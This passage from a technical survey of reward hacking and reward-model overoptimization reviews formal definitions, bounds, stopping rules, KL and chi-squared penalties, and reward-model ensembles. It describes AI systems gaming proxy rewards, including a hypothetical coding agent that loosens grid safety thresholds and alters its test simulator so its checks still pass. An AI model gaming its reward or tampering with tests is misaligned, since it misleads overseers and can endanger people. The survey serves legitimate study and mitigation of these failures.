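Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that choose each action based only on the current state, and so cannot make one random choice at the start and follow it throughout. Over the set of all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one is trivial or they are equivalent. The result still holds when the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies, or to nearly deterministic ones, because it still contains small variations in every direction.

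If a finite set of policies includes at least two that behave differently, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some nontrivial reward function that is not equivalent to it. One way to find this second function is to change the original reward gradually until two policies tie, stopping before their order reverses.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the theorem suggests that any reward model that isn't a perfect copy of the goal is hackable. The definition therefore can't help a developer choose between a good reward model and a terrible one. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is "arguably too strict". It counts disagreements of any size, including harmless ones. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy gives no credit for solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may also never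 lead to hacking, because training may not find the bad policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could ignore differences below some size, or weight each disagreement by how likely training is to encounter it.

The theorem implies that a designer cannot safely write a narrow reward for a narrow task and then optimize it without limit. Preventing hacking requires restricting the policies or the optimization. Wang and colleagues attribute to Skalse and colleagues the idea that hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy lowers the true reward. This resembles Skalse and colleagues' informal description, but their formal definition does not involve an optimizer.

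### The geometry of the turning point

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) also consider the optimizer. They study "Goodharting", in which the true return first rises and then falls as training raises the proxy.

Their explanation is geometric. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The possible occupancy measures form a shape with flat sides and a deterministic policy at each corner. A reward function is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy roughly along the steepest path in that direction that stays inside the shape.

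Suppose there are two states, which the agent visits equally often whatever it does, and that it can go left or right in each. Let x run from −1 (always left in state 1) to 1 (always right), and let y do the same for state 2. The policies then fill a square. Apart from a constant factor, let

proxy return = 0.8x + 0.6y

true return = 0.8x − 0.6y.

The two rewards favour the same action in state 1 and different actions in state 2. Their directions are 74° apart. Training starts at the centre of the square, where the agent chooses actions at random.

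| Stage | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path reaches the edge of the square | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Until the agent reaches the edge, the improvement in state 1 outweighs the damage in state 2. At the edge, the agent always goes right in state 1, so it cannot improve there. The proxy can rise further only if the agent goes right more often in state 2, where going right is a mistake.

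More generally, if the two directions are less than 90° apart and training starts inside the shape, the true return rises at first. Whenever the path meets a side, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true return. The proxy also rises less steeply after each turn, so Goodharting becomes more likely as training goes on. Baker's model of bonuses has a similar angle between measure and goal, but it doesn't limit the worker's effort on any one task, so the path never has to turn.

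Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for someone who knows only that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Training should stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction.

To see why, let the proxy's direction have length 1. A step at an angle φ to it raises the proxy by cos φ per unit of distance. The true reward's direction may be up to θ further from the step, so the step could lower the true return if φ + θ > 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. In the example, the proxy rises by 1 per unit of distance until the edge and by 0.6 after it, so anyone who can't rule out an angle above 37° between the proxy and the true reward should stop at the edge, where the true return is at its peak.

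The rule protects against the worst case, but it sometimes gives up a much larger gain to avoid a small loss. Suppose θ is 40°. The rule stops at the edge, although continuing would lose about 0.01 if the true reward leans 40° from the proxy towards going left in state 2, and would gain about 0.24 if it leans 40° the other way.

To measure how common Goodharting is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables. In each, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. That share depends on how they generated the environments and proxies, so it isn't a failure rate for real systems. Drops tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, as the geometry predicts,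 but the number of states made no clear difference.

The stopping rule prevented every drop, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. In the random environments, the average loss was 10% and the median only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss.

If the true angle is larger than the estimate of θ, the rule's guarantee no longer holds. Developers may be able to estimate the angle if they can check some behaviour against the true goal, but they also need the occupancy measure, which in large environments they can only approximate by running the policy many times.

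### Correlation under a reference policy

An angle between two rewards depends on all possible behaviour, including much that nobody has ever seen or considered. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to work for some familiar range of behaviour. They therefore compare the proxy and the goal only over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, and require a positive correlation r between the two rewards there. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π optimized for the proxy gets a lower true return than the reference policy:

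J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R).

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies. Training a system on the exact opposite of the goal would produce bad results, but few people would call it reward hacking. Using the reference policy as the threshold also excludes disappointing results that are no worse than that policy's.

In one of their tasks, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The goal is to shorten journeys, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But the cars optimized for average speed block the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars behind them never get on.

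The central theorem sets a minimum for the true gain:

true gain / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain / σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the ratio of each state-action pair's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

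The proof splits the proxy, measured in standard deviations, into r times the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). A policy with a given χ² divergence can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ² times that standard deviation. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

Suppose a reward model's scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6. Keeping only the top half of a model's answers makes each of them twice as likely, so χ² is 1. The average score rises by 0.8 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.25. Keeping only the top tenth raises χ² to 9. The average score then rises by 1.75, but the bound subtracts 0.6 × √9 = 1.8, so it no longer guarantees a gain. With a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed gain for the top tenth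 would be about 0.5. The true gain can be much larger than the bound. If the errors were independent and also followed a bell curve, it would be 1.4 for the top tenth at a correlation of 0.8.

The argument for a chi-squared penalty builds on this. Unlike KL divergence, χ² doesn't take logarithms, so it penalizes a policy much more heavily for making rare answers far more likely, as the catastrophic policies constructed by Kwa and colleagues do. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of 1 + χ², so the two penalties are closely related.

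Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend applying the penalty to the occupancy measure. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state, and small differences in actions can add up over a long task. In their diabetes task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time differs little from the reference policy under the usual penalty, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure reflects this difference because it includes glucose levels. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

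They tested the penalties on five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at whichever penalty strength worked best. Higher is better. Occupancy penalties can count states alone or states with actions, and the table shows the better result of the two.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
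| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, all five policies did much worse than the reference policy, so they count as hacking. Moving the penalty from actions to occupancy made a large difference on the pandemic and glucose tasks, where penalties on actions hardly improved on the reference policy.

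The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. KL did better on the pandemic task. For the language model, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, though the χ² runs were more consistent. The "true" reward in that task was also just a larger reward model. In all five tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, which a developer usually can't do.

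The definition's main weakness is that it depends heavily on the reference policy. If that policy is poor, a model could blatantly exploit its reward model and still not count as hacking, as long as it did slightly better than the reference policy. In the two-state example above, the random starting policy is a natural reference. The correlation under it is 0.28, and the true return rises from 0 to a final value of 0.2, so this definition doesn't count the result as hacking, even though the last part of training did harm.

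### How much information a safe proxy needs

A reference policy's familiar behaviour may be a poor guide to what a far more capable system could do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy that scores best on its proxy. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them.

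In one hypothetical example, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks that the code passes simulation tests. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and equipment shuts down to protect itself. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the count, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The danger in this model comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that took random actions would probably never get a change to the code accepted.

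Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best average result a policy can achieve with no information about the environment or the goal. A robot with such a policy would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second is the result when a very capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to what people want, which they expect to be much worse. A catastrophe is an expected true value below some threshold v between these baselines.

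To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must carry a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D, where

D = v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w)).

Here w is the average true reward from pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these probabilities.

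Dividing by p accounts for the fact that the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If only one outcome in 1,000 is attainable, the agent will go down the proxy's ranking until it finds one it can reach, which takes about 1,000 tries on average. So roughly the top 1,000 outcomes have to be mostly safe, not just the first.

With v = 0.5 and w = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent, because specifying a single outcome in full might take terabytes. But D grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. For D to reach a terabyte, w would have to be about one divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Safe outcomes could be that rare if an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will ever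 observe, since almost all possible records are gibberish, but one short rule would exclude the gibberish.

The theorem excludes such a rule because it assumes that the reward of one outcome can't be used to infer the reward of any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into clusters that share a reward. The formula then depends on the chance of reaching a cluster. They argue that this chance may be just as small, assuming that an agent can reach either all of a cluster's outcomes or none. That seems wrong for a cluster like "the grid runs as it does today", which the operator can nearly always bring about. If p is close to 1, the minimum falls to about 4 bits. The theorem describes a real difficulty, but the enormous numbers depend on how little can be inferred about one outcome from another. It also applies only to a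 proxy that the designer fixes in advance, so it doesn't rule out the kind of updating that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose.

A companion result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can provide, some proxy within that limit, optimized at the right pressure, lets the agent do better than any uninformed policy. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, since otherwise there would be nothing to gain. The agent maximizes the proxy multiplied by the pressure λ, minus a KL penalty for moving away from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. Language model training makes the same trade-off, with λ equal to 1/β.

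For example, suppose nearly all policies are harmless. Half of these are worth 0.6 and score 1 on the proxy, and the other half are worth 0.4 and score 0. One policy in a billion exploits the proxy. It scores 10 and is worth −1.

| Pressure λ | Probability of the exploit | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One in a billion | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.41 |
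| 3 | 99.9% | −1.00 |

Mild pressure makes the better of the harmless policies more likely to be chosen, while the exploit remains very unlikely. Doubling the pressure from 1.5 to 3 changes the result from the best in the table to the worst. Goldilocks' Law proves that a helpful level of pressure exists but doesn't show how to find it. In the example, the right level depends on how rare the exploit is and how highly it scores, and a developer would probably know neither.

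Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use a similar model to ask how much good a limited amount of preference data can do. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K nats, the expected gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers and p is now the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p at 1% and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7, so the gain can't exceed about 4.2σ, and allowing more than 8.7 nats doesn't raise that limit. Ten times as much data would raise it by only about 12%. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. This model also treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so data that generalizes well could support larger gains.

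### What each definition counts as hacking

Some of these papers do not call the failure they define "reward hacking". The last column of the table applies each criterion to the two-state example, where the true return rises from 0 to 0.35 and then falls to 0.2. The reference policy is the random starting policy, and the threshold is that policy's return.

| Work | What counts as failure | What prevents it | Does the two-state example count? |
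|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Optimization eventually takes utility below a chosen level | Fixing whatever the proxy omits, or updating the proxy | No |
| Skalse and colleagues | The proxy and the goal rank some two policies in opposite orders, even if training never finds them | An equivalent proxy, or a restricted set of policies | Yes |
| Karwowski and colleagues | The true return rises and then falls as training raises the proxy | A small enough angle between the rewards, or stopping early | Yes |
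| Laidlaw and colleagues | The true return ends below the reference policy's, although the proxy correlated with the goal under that policy | A high correlation and a small χ² | No |
| Marklund and colleagues | The expected true value is below a threshold no higher than the best uninformed policy achieves | A very informative proxy, or limited capability | No |

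## Measured curves of reward-model overoptimization

Every definition in that table compares the proxy with a true return, which is hard to observe in a real language model. Plotting true reward against optimization pressure requires measuring answer quality at many stages of training. People disagree about answers and the differences between stages are small, so each point on the curve takes many human comparisons. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided these comparisons by using a large reward model in place of people. They were the first to systematically measure overoptimization, the range in which a higher proxy score comes with a lower true one.

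### A gold model in place of people

Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. OpenAI had built it as the reward model for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. In the experiments its score, the gold reward, is the true goal by definition. The procedure had four steps:

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
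2. In each of 100,000 pairs, the answer with the higher gold reward counted as the preferred one.
3. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, and kept the rest for testing.
4. They optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

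They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of 1.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and that answer had a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the highest proxy score was 0.90, for a muddled sentence about tornadoes with a gold reward of −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts.

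### Two laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues use the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. They found that the average gold reward R closely follows

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. Both depend on the reward model and its training data, and their values differ between the two methods.

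For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², which has a slope of α − 2βd. R therefore peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and R is α²/(4β). R falls back to zero at twice that value of d, which is four times the KL divergence.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 nats. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples per prompt.

| n | KL in nats | d | Gold reward |
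|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.904 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.178 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.249 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.250 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.162 |

Drawing ten samples per prompt achieves 72% of the possible gain. Going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 costs about 43 times as much and loses 7% of the gain. A developer would have to draw about 200 billion samples per prompt to lose all of it, so with these values excessive best-of-n sampling mostly wastes money.

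For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), with height β × e^(α/β − 1).

R returns to zero when d is e times its value at the peak, or at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Because β is in the exponent, a small change in it moves the peak a long way. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats with a height of 1.8. With β = 0.5, it is at 7.4 nats with a height of 1.4. Reinforcement learning can also move much further from the starting policy than best-of-n can, so the falling part of its curve matters more in practice.

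Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The law then predicted the gold reward well when they sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they could check only whether a curve fitted to the early part of a run predicted the later part. This is a weaker test because they had not chosen that formula in advance.

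Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several against their data, rather than deriving them from a theory. They say the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They found no good formula for the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β with both methods, which by the formulas above makes the peak higher and later. The change was smooth enough to predict the peak for one size of reward model from results for the others. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so only β had to vary with size.

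More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693 (lower is better). One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization in these experiments. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization. But both reached their peak gold reward at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They tested only these two sizes, so a trend could still exist.

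A KL penalty made reinforcement learning settle closer to the starting policy. But at any given divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The proxy score at the same divergence was higher with the penalty, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. This failure is milder than the one in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, where a KL penalty gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors.

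Developers can also collect fresh comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model. Suppose they do this in k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k with the same α and β. One round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so all k rounds together gain

d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, splitting the training into two rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.8 to about 3.0. The formula also implies that k rounds make the peak k times as high, which can't continue forever. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the rounds become too short, and they did not test the prediction.

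### The curves and the four variants

Gao and colleagues interpret their results using Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants, and attribute the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart. Part of every gain in the proxy score is noise, so the proxy score rises faster than the gold reward from the beginning. But as the hiring example showed, noise that follows a bell curve can't make the gold reward fall, so something else must explain β.

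"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that the decline in true reward is mostly extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. This explanation fits the finding that β, the coefficient behind the decline, is smaller for larger reward models, which may cope better with unfamiliar answers.

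Causal Goodhart would look much like the regressional kind in these experiments. For example, if informative answers tend to be both long and good, selecting for length may yield long answers that aren't informative. Gao and colleagues did not expect any adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They caution against extrapolating their scaling laws to models that can.

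This is only a plausible interpretation, because two fitted numbers are not enough to tell four mechanisms apart. Independent errors with heavy tails could also make the gold reward rise and then fall, even if the relationship between proxy and goal stayed the same.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but it does have an implicit reward, which for an answer y is

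β × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, not the coefficient in Gao's laws. The implicit reward is the reward for which π would be the optimal policy, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Training raises the implicit reward of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths, and used GPT-4 to measure how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then fell with all three methods. Under weak penalties, most runs did best after only a quarter of the training data.

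The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. The largest overoptimized less, and hardly at all when trained with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one.

Gao's law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The rise and fall in win rate is therefore better established than the exact formula.

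Rafailov and colleagues suspect the cause is that the data constrain the policy too little. Suppose a dataset compares answers A and B twice, each answer wins once, and answer C is never compared with anything. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also does so fits the data perfectly. It could give each of them 50%, or give each 1% and leave 98% for C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so training can shift probability to answers that nobody has judged. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison, all three methods did this.

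### More accurate judges can train worse policies

For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences had almost no relationship with the win rate. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar problem with separate judges, which are language models that read two stories and name the better one. Some judges reasoned in writing first, and others gave only a verdict.

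The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for stories. Raychev and colleagues used it to label the training data for judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which they then used to train policies that write stories. At every size, judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often than verdict-only judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge got a higher gold rating. In five of the eight, the gap was larger than the uncertainty from resampling the comparisons.

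Raychev and colleagues also saved several versions of one reasoning judge during its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss are equally robust to optimization. These results suggest that test accuracy is not enough to choose a judge, at least for creative writing. They don't show that reasoning is the cause, because Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods.

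The judge's size was a better guide to its usefulness. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, verdict-only judges became more useful as they grew, up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Weaker penalties also mostly gave higher gold ratings, and the weakest one tested gave the highest, so those runs had probably not yet reached the point where more divergence does harm.

### Ensembles of reward models

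If different reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them may not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and tried three ways of combining their scores:

- take the mean;
- take the lowest score;
- take the mean and subtract λ times the variance, which penalizes disagreement.

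Suppose one of the five reward models has a fault that answer A exploits, and that λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 from each model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean still favours the exploit, while the two more cautious rules favour B.

Coste and colleagues used a setup like Gao's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they reversed 25% of the preference labels at random, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% with the noisy labels. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

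With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the gold reward. Most of the benefit of combining reward models came from the first four. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one model with three output layers achieved about the same gold reward as three separate models and used less compute.

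Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They suspected that reward models built from the same pretrained language model make too many of the same mistakes. To test this, they pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each pretrained model. On familiar data, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. But two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

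On one summarization task, best-of-n summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the unoptimized policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. An ensemble of five reward models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five from different runs raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, the judged score also fell least often with ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs.

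Even these ensembles allowed several kinds of reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries from a model trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source. Summaries from a model trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, since making fewer claims leaves fewer chances to be wrong.

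No method of combining reward models' scores can detect an error that all the models share. If all five models score a list 3 points too high, the mean, the lowest score and the variance-adjusted score are too high by the same amount. Reward models' scores tend to differ on answers that are hard to rank and resemble the training data. Far from that data, the models can all extrapolate the same pattern wrongly, so similar scores there are weak evidence that an answer is good.

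This may also explain why Coste and colleagues got better results. The noise in their data consisted of random mistakes, which have no consistent pattern for a reward model to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons on two of their three tasks, and people may consistently favour features such as length. Every reward model trained on those comparisons can then learn the same bias.

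### How much good a given amount of data can do

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no simple law for it. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. It comes from the limit on the expected gain described in the previous part, which for M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats is

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

with σ again the standard deviation of the true reward and p the share of answers relevant to a prompt. The proof treats the two limits separately and assumes that rewards follow a bell curve.

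The limit from K follows from a standard inequality about KL divergence. For any positive number t, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. Even a developer who knew the compared answers perfectly could do no better than choose the best of about 2pM. The largest of N draws from a bell curve is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which gives the second limit. The extra 1 accounts for the option of choosing an average answer. For the 1,000 applicants in the hiring example, this formula gives 3.7 standard deviations, and the exact figure is 3.24.

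In the earlier example, where p was 1%, 300,000 comparisons allowed a gain of at most 4.2σ. With only 600 comparisons, the limit falls to 2.3σ, and increasing the KL budget beyond 2.6 nats can't raise it.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can get fairly close to the limit by picking about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair. For large budgets, this can achieve a gain of about σ√(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Even when the data limit the gain, the upper limit is only about 1.4 times as high.

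For the experiment, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and made 300 comparisons for each. The smallest training set used 2 prompts (600 comparisons), and the largest used all 1,000 (300,000 comparisons). They then tested each proxy on 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

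They fitted several formulas of the form a + b × f(M) to ten of these peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation a formula accounts for, for the smallest proxy. For the last column, they drew the labels at random from the preference formula, which changed about a third of the labels.

| f(M) | R², exact labels | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
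| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They can barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When scaled to match at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. Statistical tests did favour √(log M) for the two larger proxies when the labels were exact.

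The law also held when best-of-n was replaced with the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which was calculated from the same 8,192 answers rather than trained by reinforcement learning. The gold rewards for the four prompts examined were somewhat lopsided, so the law doesn't seem to depend on an exact bell curve.

The experiment supports the shape of the law better than it supports the explanation. In the theorem, a comparison gives no information about any answer outside the compared pair. But the test prompts were all new, and their answers had not appeared in the comparisons, so the theorem, taken literally, would imply almost no gain. The proxies did well because they generalized from old answers to new ones, which the theory represents only loosely, through p. The fit also leaves a and b free, so it doesn't test whether the limit is the right size.

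### Why the limit levels off when the curves fall

Aouad and colleagues' formula levels off as K grows, while the gold reward in Gao's experiments eventually falls. The two are compatible because the formula limits what the best policy within a budget can achieve. A policy that stays within 6 nats also stays within 10, so a larger budget cannot lower the best possible result.

Gao's curves show what happens when a developer uses the whole optimization budget on one imperfect proxy. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward at 10 nats is 1.16. A developer with a budget of 10 nats can still get the maximum of 1.25 by stopping at 6.25 nats.

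Aouad and colleagues measured the heights of such peaks but not what happens after them, and they used the gold reward to find each peak. A developer without a gold model would have to guess when to stop optimizing, and would usually do somewhat worse than the fitted law predicts.

### Checking the curves with people

Gold models remain the usual method. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that nearly all earlier studies used artificial settings because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. Its own, more realistic experiment used GPT-4o to imitate people. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a study of repeated retraining, also used a gold model, which had 7 billion parameters.

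A gold model may share some of the proxies' faults, in which case it will miss the harm when a policy exploits them. Gao and colleagues built their gold model and proxies from the same family of language models, and they mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they replaced their usual evaluator with a language model that had not seen the preference data and detected more overoptimization.

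The gold model can also be wrong. In Gao's riddle, the best of 30,000 answers was a sentence about potholes letting in water and damaging vehicles. Its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the 0.48 for "A sponge".

Raychev and colleagues checked their main result with a different, much larger judge. It picked the stories from policies trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage. In one setting, 94% of the stories from such a policy at its highest gold rating opened with the same line. A reader who saw several of them would probably rate them lower than a judge that compares one pair at a time.

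The few tests with human judges show a rise and fall. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained policies against a reward model with different KL penalties, and people compared the resulting summaries. As optimization increased, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. For the most heavily optimized policies, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with what people preferred. The study came two years before Gao's experiments but had too few data points to fit a scaling law.

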